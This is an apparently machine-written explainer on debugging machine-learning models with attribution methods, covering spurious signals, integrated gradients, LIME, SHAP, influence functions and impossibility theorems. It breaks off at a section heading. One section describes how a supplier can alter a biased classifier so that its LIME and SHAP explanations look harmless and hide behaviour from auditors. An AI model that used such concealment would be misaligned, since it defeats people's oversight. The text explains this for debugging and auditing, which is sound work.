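# Using explanations to find and fix faults in machine-learning models in low-stakes settings

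## What it means to debug a model with explanations, and what makes a setting low-stakes

Debugging a machine-learning model means finding out why it makes mistakes and fixing it. An engineer builds such a model by collecting examples, such as correctly tagged photographs, and running an optimisation procedure that adjusts the model's parameters (a large set of numbers, sometimes many billions) until its outputs match the examples. Because no one wrote the model's rules by hand, there is usually no faulty line of code to correct when it gets something wrong, so engineers use explanations to look for the cause. An explanation here is anything they compute from a trained model to show what its output depends on, such as a heat map over a photograph or a ranked list of the training examples behind an answer.

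In the MIT doctoral thesis *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, Adebayo (2022) described explanations as the default tool for debugging models but judged that the evidence at the time did not justify that status. How good the tools have to be depends on how much harm a missed fault does. A method that finds most faults may be good enough when a missed one annoys someone for a second, but inadequate when it injures someone.

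### Why a good score can hide a fault

*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) defines a bug, or fault, as contamination in the learning or prediction pipeline that makes a model predict wrongly or learn associations that will cause errors. In his thesis, Adebayo also gives a narrower, numerical definition. For an input x with true label y, a model f has a bug when ‖f(x) − y‖ ≥ τ, where the user chooses the tolerance τ. If a house is worth $100,000 and the user tolerates an error of $10,000, a prediction of $95,000 is fine and a prediction of $50,000 is a bug. The numerical definition covers only errors on particular inputs, while the wider one also covers bad associations that have not yet caused an error, which a good score does not reveal.

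Engineers normally test a model on held-out data, examples they set aside before training. If they choose these examples at random, the held-out data will contain the same accidental patterns as the training data. Adebayo imagines a collection in which all the horse pictures come from one website that stamps its watermark on them. A model can learn that the watermark means "horse". It then scores well on the held-out pictures, because those horses carry the watermark too, but fails on horse pictures from other websites.

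The watermark is a spurious signal (or shortcut), a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection to the task. To make this measurable, Adebayo defines a feature as spurious if its correlation with the label differs between two sources of data by more than a chosen tolerance. In his example, a hospital's tag on chest X-rays correlates with pneumonia at 0.8 in one hospital and at 0.0 in another, where no image has a tag. The definition is practical, but it requires a second source of data and some idea of which feature to compare. Adebayo therefore separates known spurious signals, which the tester already suspects, from unknown ones. In practice, the tester often has no particular feature in mind.

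How much an engineer can learn from a score also depends on how the test data were chosen. *Model Science* (Biecek and Samek, 2025), which proposes a discipline devoted to analysing finished models, ranks evaluations by level. Level 1 reuses the training data. Level 2 uses a random split, which the paper calls "optimistic" because it assumes that the model will work under the same conditions its examples came from. Level 3 uses data deliberately taken from a later year, another region or a different device; audit teams in financial institutions test credit-scoring models this way. At levels 4 and 5, testers search for inputs that break the model, with limited access to its internals at level 4 and full access at level 5. Biecek and Samek say that few models are tested at the higher levels.

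A hidden vulnerability is a fault that ordinary test accuracy does not reveal. Suppose 2 percent of the photographs in a test set show cats outdoors, and a tagger fails on half of those. The fault lowers accuracy by one percentage point, but the overall figure does not show that the lost point comes from a single kind of picture. If the test set contains no outdoor cats, the fault does not lower accuracy at all.

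Adebayo's thesis closes with the real case of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which beat the European champion Fan Hui in October 2015. The team then invited him to test it before its match against Lee Sedol, and after playing it at all hours he found what he called a big weakness. David Silver, who led the team, described "tricky lumps of knowledge" in which the program could mistake dead stones for living ones, and said the team could hardly predict when it would enter one. They went into the match without a fix. Fan Hui found the weakness without an explanation tool, by playing games and watching the moves. This is a black-box test, one that uses only a model's inputs and outputs, and any explanation method has to be measured against such tests.

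Reading the code would not have helped the engineer. A photo tagger's code describes layers of arithmetic, and the same code produces a different tagger when trained on different photographs. What the tagger has learned is stored in its parameters, which have no names or comments. Adebayo argues that repairing a complex system requires knowing its components, their normal behaviour and the connections between them. Programmers know these things about ordinary software, at least in outline, but nobody starts with that knowledge of a trained network. Explanations are attempts to recover some of it after training.

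### Where faults come from

Adebayo and colleagues sort faults by whether they arise in the training data, the model's parameters, or the inputs the model receives in use.

Faults in the training data include spurious signals and wrong labels. If every bird in a set of holiday pictures appears against a blue sky, for example, a model may learn to treat blue sky as a sign of a bird. Someone sorting pictures in a hurry may label a few hundred foxes "dog". Neither fault is unusual. Adebayo cites experiments in which networks learned a spurious association from as few as three training examples, and a 2022 check of a thousand items from a Google dataset of emotions in text, which found errors in about 30 percent of the labels.

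A model's parameters can be faulty even when the data is perfect and training goes well. For example, when an app update loads the tagger's parameters from a file, a bug in the loading code might leave the last layer at its random starting values. The model on the phone would then differ from the one the engineers trained.

In the remaining class of faults, the training data and the parameters are sound, and the problem lies in the input. For example, a new version of the camera software might swap the red and blue channels before passing a picture to the model, so that oranges appear blue. The users might also change, so that a tagger trained on daylight photographs starts to receive pictures from night clubs.

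Engineers need to know the source of a fault to choose the right repair. For example, retraining won't fix swapped colours, and reloading the parameters won't fix foxes labelled "dog". Adebayo's thesis leaves out ordinary programming errors and failures of training, such as a small digit-reading network that never gets above 70 percent on its own training data. Engineers have older and better tools for programming errors, and training failures show up before there is a finished model to explain. The scheme also assumes supervised learning, in which each training example comes with a right answer. A language model that learns from raw text fits the scheme less neatly, though engineers can still ask where a fault came in.

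### Four families of tools

Input attribution scores each part of a single input by how much it contributed to a trained model's output. The parts may be pixels, words or table columns. For an image, the engineer can draw the scores over the picture as a heat map. Methods differ in how they calculate the scores, and the differences matter, but engineers use them all to see which parts of the input the output depended on.

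Training-data attribution ranks the training examples by how much each contributed to a given prediction. An engineer who asks why a photograph of a fox was tagged "dog" may find mislabelled foxes at the top of the list. The method requires access to the training data, which users of someone else's model rarely have.

Other tools examine a network's internal features. A network turns each input into a long series of numbers, its activations, and researchers look for patterns in them that correspond to something a person can name. In concept methods, the engineer names a feature in advance ("stripes", "hospital tag") and measures how far a prediction depends on it. With a sparse autoencoder (SAE), she doesn't have to name features in advance, so she can find ones she would not have thought to look for. An SAE is a second network that researchers train to rewrite the first network's activations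 as a few active features from a large dictionary. Each feature in the dictionary is called a latent, and a person gives it a meaning by looking at the inputs that activate it. Biecek and Samek cite 2025 work on CLIP, a network that matches images with captions, in which researchers used SAEs to find that stray text in a picture strongly influenced predictions.

In input synthesis, the engineer picks an output and has a program construct an input that produces it, either from noise or by altering an existing picture until the model's answer flips. If the picture that most strongly produces the answer "horse" contains a watermark, the model may be relying on watermarks to recognize horses. Some methods look for a small, plausible change to one picture, and others look for one general change that flips the answer for many pictures. Biecek and Samek treat synthetic inputs as a stress test as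 well as an explanation, since each one that flips the answer is a case on which the model can fail.

### A debugging session

Suppose users complain that a photo app tags their pictures of empty sofas as "cat". Starting from this symptom, an engineer collects two hundred of these pictures and computes heat maps, which highlight the cushions. The heat maps also highlight the cushions in pictures that do contain a cat.

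An obvious hypothesis is that the tagger treats a sofa as a sign of a cat. It could have learned this in at least two ways, which need different repairs. Most of the cats in the training data may have been lying on sofas, or an automatic cropping step may have cut the cats out of the frame and left bare sofas labeled "cat". The heat maps could look the same in either case, so the engineer uses training-data attribution, finds whole cats on sofas at the top of the ranking, and provisionally drops the cropping hypothesis.

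She tests her hypothesis with an intervention, changing the suspected cause and watching the output. When she replaces the sofa with lawn in a hundred pictures of cats on sofas, the average score for "cat" falls from 0.9 to 0.4. Adding a sofa to a hundred pictures without cats raises the score from 0.1 to 0.6. Because any clumsy edit can change a model's output, she also replaces patches of wall of the same size, and the score hardly moves. If the sofa edits had made no difference either, she would have had to give up the hypothesis, however strongly the explanation highlighted the cushions. The test is necessary because input attributions can highlight a signal that the model does not rely on, as Adebayo found in controlled tests.

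She could run a similar test inside the network, using what researchers call steering. If a sparse autoencoder contains a latent that is active on sofas, she can remove that latent's direction from the activations and see whether the tag disappears.

To repair the model, she adds pictures of cats on lawns and of sofas without cats, and retrains it. She then tests it again with the same edits, new photographs and all the other tags, because the retrained model may now rely on the blanket that often lies on the sofa instead of the sofa itself, or may have become worse at recognising furniture.

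Adebayo borrows a standard for understanding from Jonas and Kording, who applied the methods of neuroscience to a microprocessor in 2017. By this standard, a person understands a system if they can repair a broken one. Adebayo acknowledges that switching a device off and on often repairs it without any understanding, but replies that such a fix is unreliable and will often fail to prevent the next breakdown. The engineer could treat the photo tagger in a similar way, by adding ten thousand assorted pictures and retraining it, without ever learning that the sofas caused the trouble. That may be good enough for a photo app. But the debugging session above began with a complaint, and this approach is a poor choice where nobody can wait for the next one.

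### What makes a setting low-stakes

The stakes depend on how a model is used and can't be determined from the model alone. They can usually be judged by how much harm one error does, whether anyone notices it, and whether they can undo it. If a photo app wrongly tags a picture "cat", the owner can see the tag and remove it with a tap. A missing tag is slightly worse, because an owner who searches for "cat" won't see that the picture is missing from the results. If the app's makers use the same tagger to decide which pictures to delete from a full phone, an error may be neither noticed nor reversible.

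The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* similarly sorts automation projects into four impact levels, based partly on how long a decision lasts and how easily it can be reversed. An older wording, in the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, ranged from decisions that are "reversible and brief" to those that are "irreversible and perpetual".

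In research on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, "low-stakes" has a more technical meaning. Christiano (2021), in *low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Only average behaviour matters, measured over a period much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Formally, the goal is a total value within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would have achieved, where T is the number of decisions, ρ bounds the difference in value that any single decision can make, and k is the delay, counted in decisions, before retraining can take account of new data. If ρk is 1, and ignoring constants, the permitted total shortfall is about 100 after ten thousand decisions and about 1,000 after a million, so the shortfall per decision falls from 0.01 to 0.001.

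The everyday questions correspond to terms in this formula. A more harmful error raises ρ, and so does an irreversible one, because Christiano counts a decision's effects on everything that follows. An unnoticed error increases k or, worse, is never recorded as an error in the new data. Mathematicians have proved bounds of this form for convex losses, where training cannot get stuck in a local optimum, but neural networks do not meet that condition. Christiano gives reasons to expect something similar for them, but no proof. His argument also assumes a good way of scoring decisions. He warns that where people cannot understand what a system is doing, things can deteriorate through many small steps, each of them low-stakes.

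A low-stakes setting can still be important. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) applies only where it takes many bad actions to cause an unacceptable outcome, but it says some highly consequential deployments might qualify, such as early advanced systems that do safety research under careful conditions. Average performance can also hide errors concentrated in small groups. Adebayo notes that models tend to do worse on groups with few training examples, and an error that is trivial once matters more to someone who encounters it every day.

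Engineers of aircraft or medical devices grade a system's criticality by the worst consequence of its failure, and the grade determines how much evidence they must produce before the system enters service. Good average performance does not lower the grade. The photo tagger has low criticality because even its worst tag does little harm, whereas a pedestrian detector in a car has high criticality even if it fails once in ten million frames. Debugging the tagger succeeds if it removes faults faster than they annoy people, but somebody has to argue that no dangerous fault remains in the detector, and finding faults does not establish that, however many are found.

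### Explaining to debug and explaining to justify

People want explanations for different purposes, and much of the disagreement over whether explanations "work" comes from confusing these purposes. *Position* (Biecek and Samek, 2024) distinguishes two cultures of explanation, named after the attacking and defending teams in computer security. RED explanations are for researching, exploring and debugging models. Developers and auditors use them, mostly while building a model, and can handle complicated output if it is faithful to the model and they can act on it. BLUE explanations serve responsibility, law, trust and ethics. They go to the customer or patient who has received a decision, and must be simple.

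Whether an explanation is useful depends on its purpose. Suppose that a heat map for a tumour detector highlights the corner of the scan instead of the tumour. The map is useless for reassuring a patient, but it may be very useful to a debugger, because the mismatch may lie in the model. For this reason, Biecek and Samek object to grading explanations by how well they agree with an expert's outline of the tumour. They also reject the demand that every new method be validated in a study of lay users. If only developers will see the output, the method should be judged by whether it measurably benefits them.

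In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin urged her colleagues to stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and to use interpretable models instead. Biecek and Samek reply that her criticism applies to explanations used for justification, which can make a bad model seem reasonable, and that explanations for debugging belong above all in high-stakes work. They have a point about the purpose, but a reason to use these explanations in high-stakes work doesn't show that they are reliable there. A plausible heat map can mislead a developer as easily as a patient. Developers need explanations that are faithful to the model, and that depends first on how the scores are computed.

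## How attribution scores are computed and what the mathematics guarantees

Input attribution scores each part of an input, such as a region of a picture, by how much it mattered to the model's output. "Mattered" can be defined in more than one way, and the resulting formulas can give different scores for the same picture. Someone debugging a model mostly wants the scores to help her predict how the output will change if she changes the input, the data or the model. Mathematicians have proved a good deal about the scores, but much of it concerns properties other than how well they support such predictions.

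### Gradients and integrated gradients

The simplest score is the gradient. For a model f and an input x, the score of feature i is the partial derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ at x, the rate at which the output changes when that feature alone changes slightly. Deep-learning libraries already compute derivatives for training, so they can produce the scores for every pixel in an image in one backward pass through the network. Engineers often multiply each derivative by the value of its feature, because in a linear model this product is the feature's contribution to the output.

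A gradient measures how the output responds to very small changes in the input x, so it can miss the effect of a larger change. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) illustrates this with a one-variable network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is z for positive z and 0 otherwise. The output rises linearly from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 the gradient is therefore 0, even though changing x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

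Their remedy, integrated gradients, requires a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. A program moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradients it meets on the way, and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has travelled:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, with baseline 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average slope is 0.5, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1. Real programs replace the integral with a sum over evenly spaced points. If the software treats the kink at x = 1 as flat, the score comes to 0.9 with 20 points and 0.98 with 100. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually approximate the integral to within 5 percent, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. An engineer can check the approximation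 because integrated gradients satisfy completeness, which means that the scores of all the features add up to f(x) − f(x′).

The gradient's score of 0 and integrated gradients' score of 1 are both correct, but they describe different changes in x. Reducing x from 2 to 1.9 leaves the output unchanged, while reducing it to 0 lowers the output by 1. Neither score gives the effect of reducing x from 2 to 0.7, which lowers the output by 0.3.

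Sundararajan and colleagues defended integrated gradients with axioms because they could not find an experiment that would settle whether its scores were good. If erasing the highest-scoring pixels lowers the output, the scores may be good, or the output may have dropped because the network was never trained on images with pixels erased. They listed properties that any attribution method should have. Two networks with identical outputs should get identical scores, a feature that the function does not depend on should get zero, and the scores for a weighted sum of two models should be the weighted sum of their scores. They argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that also treats interchangeable features alike.

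Other researchers later found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) fixed the argument in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, giving four sets of axioms that each single out integrated gradients within a class of methods. But a uniqueness theorem supports using a method only if one accepts the axioms, and none of these axioms concerns what happens after a model is repaired.

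The scores can still expose a fault without predicting anything. When Sundararajan and colleagues applied integrated gradients to a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a given protein, several atoms with different neighbours received exactly the same score. That was suspicious, since an atom's surroundings should matter. They traced the equal scores to an architecture that did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, without needing to know anything else about the scores.

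### Fitting a simple model around one input

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) requires no access to gradients. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start by dividing the input into parts a person can recognise, such as words or patches of similar pixels. A program then makes several thousand copies of the input with random parts removed (for a picture, it greys out patches), runs each copy through the model and records the output. Finally it fits a linear model g to these outputs, by minimising

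Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

over the copies z, where z′ lists which parts each copy still has. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original grows, and the engineer chooses the width σ. She also limits how many parts may have a non-zero coefficient, so that the result stays readable. The coefficients of g are the scores.

Ribeiro and colleagues point out two limits. If a model labels sepia-toned pictures "retro", greying out patches will not show why, because the tone is spread across the whole picture. If the model's output curves sharply even close to the input, no linear model will fit it well. The program can at least measure how badly g fits the copies and show the result to the engineer, who should distrust the coefficients when the fit is poor.

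### Shapley values

Shapley values come from cooperative game theory, where they divide a payoff among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, applied them to predictions under the name SHAP. The players are the features and the payoff is the output. Start with no features, add them one at a time in some order, and note how much the output changes when feature i joins. The Shapley value of feature i is the average of that change over all possible orders:

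φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here M is the number of features, S runs over all sets of features that leave out i, and v(S) is the expected output when only the features in S are known.

Lundberg and Lee show that, among explanations that give each feature one score and add the scores up, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The scores plus a base value must equal the model's output, an absent feature must score zero, and if the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination of other features, its score must not fall. LIME with its usual weights breaks the first condition or the third. Lundberg and Lee derived weights that make the same kind of linear regression return Shapley values. An exact calculation for M features has to cover 2^M sets of features. That is 32,768 sets for fifteen features and infeasible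 for the pixels of a photograph, so programs sample the sets or group the pixels.

Suppose a model outputs 1, for "wolf", if a picture contains snow or pointed ears, and 0 otherwise. In a picture with both, whichever feature is added first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature a score of 0.5. Yet deleting either feature alone leaves the output at 1, because the other is enough to produce it.

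If "or" is replaced with "and", the model outputs "wolf" only if it finds both features. Whichever feature is added second gets the whole 1, so the averages are again 0.5 and 0.5. In this model, deleting either feature changes the output from 1 to 0, but an engineer who saw only the scores could not tell it from the "or" model.

The score of 0.5 for snow in the "or" model is a fair division of credit for one prediction, but it does not predict how a repair will change the model's answer, on that picture or on others. Suppose she reads the score as meaning that snow is half responsible, adds photographs of wolves on grass and of other animals in snow, and retrains the model until it ignores snow. The model still labels the original picture "wolf" because of the ears, and if she judges the repair by that picture, she will think it failed. But the same repair corrects the error on a picture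 of a spaniel with drooping ears in the snow, which the model had labelled "wolf" because of the snow alone.

The engineer chooses the features in these calculations. They can be pixels, patches or columns of a table, and researchers also apply attribution to the latents of a sparse autoencoder.

### Influence functions

Training-data attribution concerns how a prediction would change if one training example had been absent. An engineer could measure this directly by deleting the example and retraining, but she would need a full training run for every example she wanted to check. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, adapted a shortcut from statistics.

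Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise the average loss, a measure of error, over n examples. If an example z gets a little extra weight, the best parameters shift slightly, and calculus gives the direction and size of the shift. The resulting effect on the loss at a test input is

influence(z, z_test) = −∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

where ∇L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters. H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, and it measures how firmly the rest of the data holds the parameters in place. Deleting z amounts to changing its weight by −1/n, so the predicted change in test loss is the influence times −1/n. To rank the training set, a program computes this number for every example and sorts.

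Storing H for a network with a million parameters would mean storing a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid storing H by using methods that only multiply it by vectors. They estimate H⁻¹∇L(z_test, θ̂) once per test input. Scoring each training example then takes little more computation than one gradient.

The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and strictly convex (shaped like a bowl, with a single lowest point) and that training has reached that point. Logistic regression on images of handwritten digits meets these conditions. Koh and Liang tested this case by deleting the 500 most influential examples one by one and retraining, and the actual changes closely matched the predicted ones. Neural networks do not meet the conditions, so Koh and Liang use a convex approximation around the parameters where training stopped. They report that the estimates remain informative.

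The formula is also a first-order estimate for one small change, whereas a repair usually changes many examples at once. Suppose a model is a single number, the average of a thousand house prices, currently $200,000. If the engineer deletes one house priced at $100,000, the estimated rise in the average is $100 and the true rise is about $100.10. If she deletes 300 houses at that price, the estimate is $30,000 and the true rise is about $42,900. *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions* (Basu, You and Feizi, 2019) adds a second-order term for groups, which brought the estimates for linear models closer to the results of actual retraining.

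Redundancy can mislead here too, as it did in the wolf example. If the training set contains two copies of the same mislabelled fox, deleting one may change almost nothing, because the model still learns the wrong label from the other. To find out what removing several hundred mislabelled foxes will do, an engineer should use the ranking to find them, then remove them and retrain the model.

### What complete and linear methods cannot reveal

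In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues show that the difficulty in the wolf example applies generally to a large class of methods, those that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores sum to the difference between the output and the average output on the baseline. Linearity, as they use the term, means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, then each feature's score depends only on its own function. SHAP and integrated gradients satisfy both.

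The theorem concerns an engineer who uses an attribution to decide between two hypotheses about how the output behaves as one feature moves up to δ from its present value, for instance that the output is flat and that it rises. Her specificity is the probability that she accepts the first hypothesis when it is true, and her sensitivity is the probability that she accepts the second when it is true, in each case for the least favourable model that fits the hypothesis. Any rule that ignores the attribution gives a sum of exactly 1. For example, a coin toss gives 0.5 and 0.5, and always choosing the second hypothesis gives 0 and 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the attribution method is complete and linear, the sum can never exceed 1, whatever rule she uses.

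These results rest on two assumptions. First, the feature must be able to vary around its present value, and some of the baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood of the input, as a black image usually does. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough that, for any behaviour near the input, it includes models that behave that way nearby and are made of two linear pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this second assumption, but linear models don't, and most attribution methods work correctly on linear models.

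The function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which is flat at x = 2, shows why the theorem holds. With a single feature and a baseline of 0, completeness requires the score at x = 2 to be f(2) − f(0), which is 1 for this function. The score is also 1 for f(x) = x/2, which is rising at x = 2, and for a function that climbs from 0 to 2 between x = 0 and x = 1 and then falls with slope −1. The three scores are the same, but a small increase in x from 2 leaves the first output unchanged, raises the second and lowers the third. Conversely, f(x) = |x − 1| scores 0 at x = 2, because it equals 1 at both x = 0 and x = 2, although its output at x = 2 is sensitive to x. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because a counterexample can include a separate term that depends only on the feature in question.

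The first three functions have different gradients (0, 0.5 and −1), so the gradient can distinguish them. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a gradient-based rule can reach a specificity and sensitivity of 1 in a sufficiently small neighbourhood. The more elaborate method, despite its better axioms, can therefore do worse than the gradient on a question about small changes. A positive score does not imply that increasing the feature would increase the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the feature is harmless.

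The theorem covers the worst case, and training may seldom produce such awkward functions. But Bilodeau and colleagues also examined simple curves of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a normal distribution. For the baselines they consider, the score has the wrong sign at x = 1 in more than a quarter of cases. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets and used the scores to judge whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that feature at all. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the five tabular datasets, but no method did on the three image datasets.

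The image results are less directly relevant to debugging than the table results. Bilodeau and colleagues treated each pixel as a feature and varied it by a tenth of its range, whereas someone debugging a model asks about larger parts of an image, such as a sofa or a watermark. However, the theorem also applies to groups of features, so it covers these larger parts too.

The debugger can measure the effect of a larger change without an attribution method. In the photo tagger example, the engineer replaced the sofa with lawn. If she uses the edited picture as the baseline for integrated gradients, only the sofa's pixels differ between baseline and input, so by completeness their scores must sum to the difference between the two outputs. That difference is the quantity she wanted, and she can also get it by running the model on both pictures and subtracting.

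### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues draw the same conclusion. Once the engineer has stated her question precisely, she can often answer it by running the model many times. To test whether the output depends on a feature, she draws n random values for it within the range that interests her and checks whether any of them moves the output by more than a tolerance ε. Assume that the output never changes faster than L times the input. Then the test never raises a false alarm, and over a range δ it detects a real dependence with probability

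1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs of the model give a detection probability of 92 percent. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features that vary together. For ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a detection rate above 90 percent takes roughly 20,000 runs. That takes a few minutes for a small classifier but may be noticeably expensive for a large model. Complete and linear methods fail even under the extra assumption about L, so that assumption does not explain the engineer's success.

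Repeated runs also have weaknesses. Edited inputs can be unlike anything the model was trained on, the concern that led Sundararajan and colleagues to use axioms, so she needs plausible edits and control edits such as the patches of wall in the sofa test. More importantly, she has to know which feature to vary. Adebayo distinguishes between known and unknown spurious signals. A direct test is better founded than any attribution when the signal is known. When it is unknown, she needs a source of candidates, and even an unreliable heat map may be worth a glance if checking its suggestion takes only a few runs and a wrong suggestion does no further harm. A heat map that shows nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence, because the theorem allows a feature to score zero even when the output depends on it.

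### Why methods disagree about the same prediction

An engineer who runs several attribution methods on one picture will often get different answers, even if none of the programs has a bug. Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou explain in *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* that this happens because there is no mathematically unique way to say how important each feature was to a decision. Each method therefore has to make assumptions, and the engineer usually gets these as default settings.

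Integrated gradients scores depend on the choice of baseline. Each score contains the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between the input and baseline values. With a black image as the baseline, this factor is zero for every black pixel, so the body of a perfectly black cat scores exactly 0, however the model uses it. With a white baseline, the cat's body could receive nonzero scores, but white pixels would score 0. Bilodeau and colleagues also found that changing the baseline altered their experimental results, and they see no way to know the right baseline in advance without strong knowledge of the data and the model.

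SHAP needs a rule for filling in the features that are missing from a set. Suppose that a model outputs 1 for snowy pictures and 0 for others, that half the training pictures are snowy, and that all the snowy pictures, and only those, carry a watermark that the model ignores. The base value is then 0.5. One rule fills in missing features from training pictures that match the known features. Under this rule, the watermark is as informative as the snow, so each gets a score of 0.25 for a snowy picture. Another rule fills in each missing feature independently, and gives snow 0.5 and the watermark 0. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP by the first rule and offer the second as a simplification to make the calculation easier. The simplification is more useful to a debugger deciding whether to erase the watermarks, though it relies on snowy pictures without watermarks, which the training data never contained.

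LIME's scores depend on how quickly the weights fall off with distance. Suppose LIME explains the wolf model with "or" using four copies of the picture: one intact, one without snow, one without ears and one without either. The intact copy has weight 1, a copy with one deletion has weight t, and the copy with two deletions has weight t². The least-squares fit then gives each feature a coefficient of t/(1 + t). If all copies count equally (t = 1), the coefficient is 0.5, the same as the Shapley value. If t is 0.1, it is about 0.09, which is closer to the true effect of a single deletion, zero. LIME also draws its copies at random, so two runs on the same picture can differ. Ribeiro and colleagues considered their method fairly robust to this noise, whereas *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) presents evidence of sources of uncertainty in the fitting process that users should not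 overlook. Rerunning LIME with a different random seed is a quick way to check how much the scores vary.

Attribution methods can disagree even when they use the same baseline. For the function min(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁, because it is the smaller of the two along the whole path. Shapley values divide the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the integrated-gradients result but concede that this preference is somewhat subjective. Programs that search for a small change to the input that flips the decision also disagree. Goethals and colleagues give the example of a refused applicant in a credit dataset, for whom one program changed only the bank-account entry, another changed only the entry for other investments, and a third changed all fourteen entries.

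Retraining is another source of disagreement between scores, which is a problem for anyone comparing them before and after a repair. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026), a preprint from May, is about features that are collinear, meaning that one nearly determines another, as with the snow and the watermark. Two training runs can then produce equally accurate models, one relying mostly on snow and the other mostly on the watermark. A ranking that is faithful to both models has to put snow first for one and the watermark first for the other, but a stable ranking has to be the same for both. A ranking can therefore be both faithful and stable only if it leaves the two features unordered, which makes it incomplete (in a sense unrelated to the completeness of scores that sum to the output).

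The core proof is only four lines long and has been verified by Lean, a proof-checking program. It doesn't show how often real features are this entangled, but many things in photographs occur together. The imbalance can be large for some kinds of model, such as gradient-boosted decision trees, which are often used for tabular data. For these, the preprint derives an attribution ratio of 1/(1 − ρ²) for features with correlation ρ, or about 5 at a correlation of 0.9, though it adds an empirical correction to this formula. If the engineer's heat map moves from the snow to the watermark after retraining, she may have fixed nothing and just got the other model. She can check by retraining several times with different random seeds and testing each model on edited pictures.

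There is little evidence that users choose among the methods on theoretical grounds. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners with experience of explanation tools. Of these, 24 had used feature attribution, with 16 different techniques among them. About half gave ease of implementation or good documentation as a reason for their choice, and 10 cited rigorous research. The paper also used a language model to classify 617 papers from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, and found that only 11 percent formally defined what an explanation should achieve. A manual check of 25 answers agreed with the language model 88 percent of the time, so the exact percentage is uncertain, but such definitions are clearly uncommon. Without one, nobody can say which of two conflicting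 heat maps is wrong.

### When someone else supplies the model

If several explanations of one decision are technically correct, whoever supplies them can pick the most convenient. Goethals and colleagues describe suppliers who could switch methods, adjust settings or rerun a randomised program until they like the result. For example, a lender could explain a refusal by the applicant's income when the applicant's demographic group would have explained it equally well. A supplier who controls the training data or the model can also alter the explanations by changing either one. Goethals and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers modified a biased classifier so that its decisions stayed biased while its LIME and SHAP explanations looked harmless. The impossibility theorem makes this unsurprising, because the scores depend partly on how a model behaves on baselines and altered copies,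 and a supplier can change that behaviour without changing the decisions customers receive.

An engineer who debugs her own model has no reason to deceive herself in this way. Bordt and colleagues distinguish adversarial settings, where the supplier and the recipient of an explanation want different things, from cooperative ones, where they share a goal. Goethals and colleagues adopt this distinction and give the example of a data scientist debugging a model for her own company as a cooperative setting. Several different explanations can be useful to her. If two methods both highlight the sofa, she has somewhat more reason to test the sofa's effect on the model. If they disagree, she has two hypotheses to test instead of one.

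Her position changes if she builds the photo tagger on a network she downloaded. The supplier may have had other interests, and a clean heat map is poor evidence that the network is free of hidden behaviour. Her position also changes when she shares her explanations. The heat map she used to find a fault may later appear in a report to a manager or an auditor as proof that the fault is gone, and by then she has an interest in the answer. Even when she works alone, she can keep adjusting the baseline until the map confirms what she already believed. It helps to choose the method and its settings before looking at the heat maps, and then to judge the maps by how the model responds to edited inputs.

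## Reports of faults found in image classifiers

Several research teams have found faults in image classifiers by studying heat maps. In the better reports, they then edited the pictures to check whether the model depended on what the maps highlighted. Researchers often call such faults Clever Hans effects, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. The best-known example involves pictures of horses.

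### The horse classifier and the source tag

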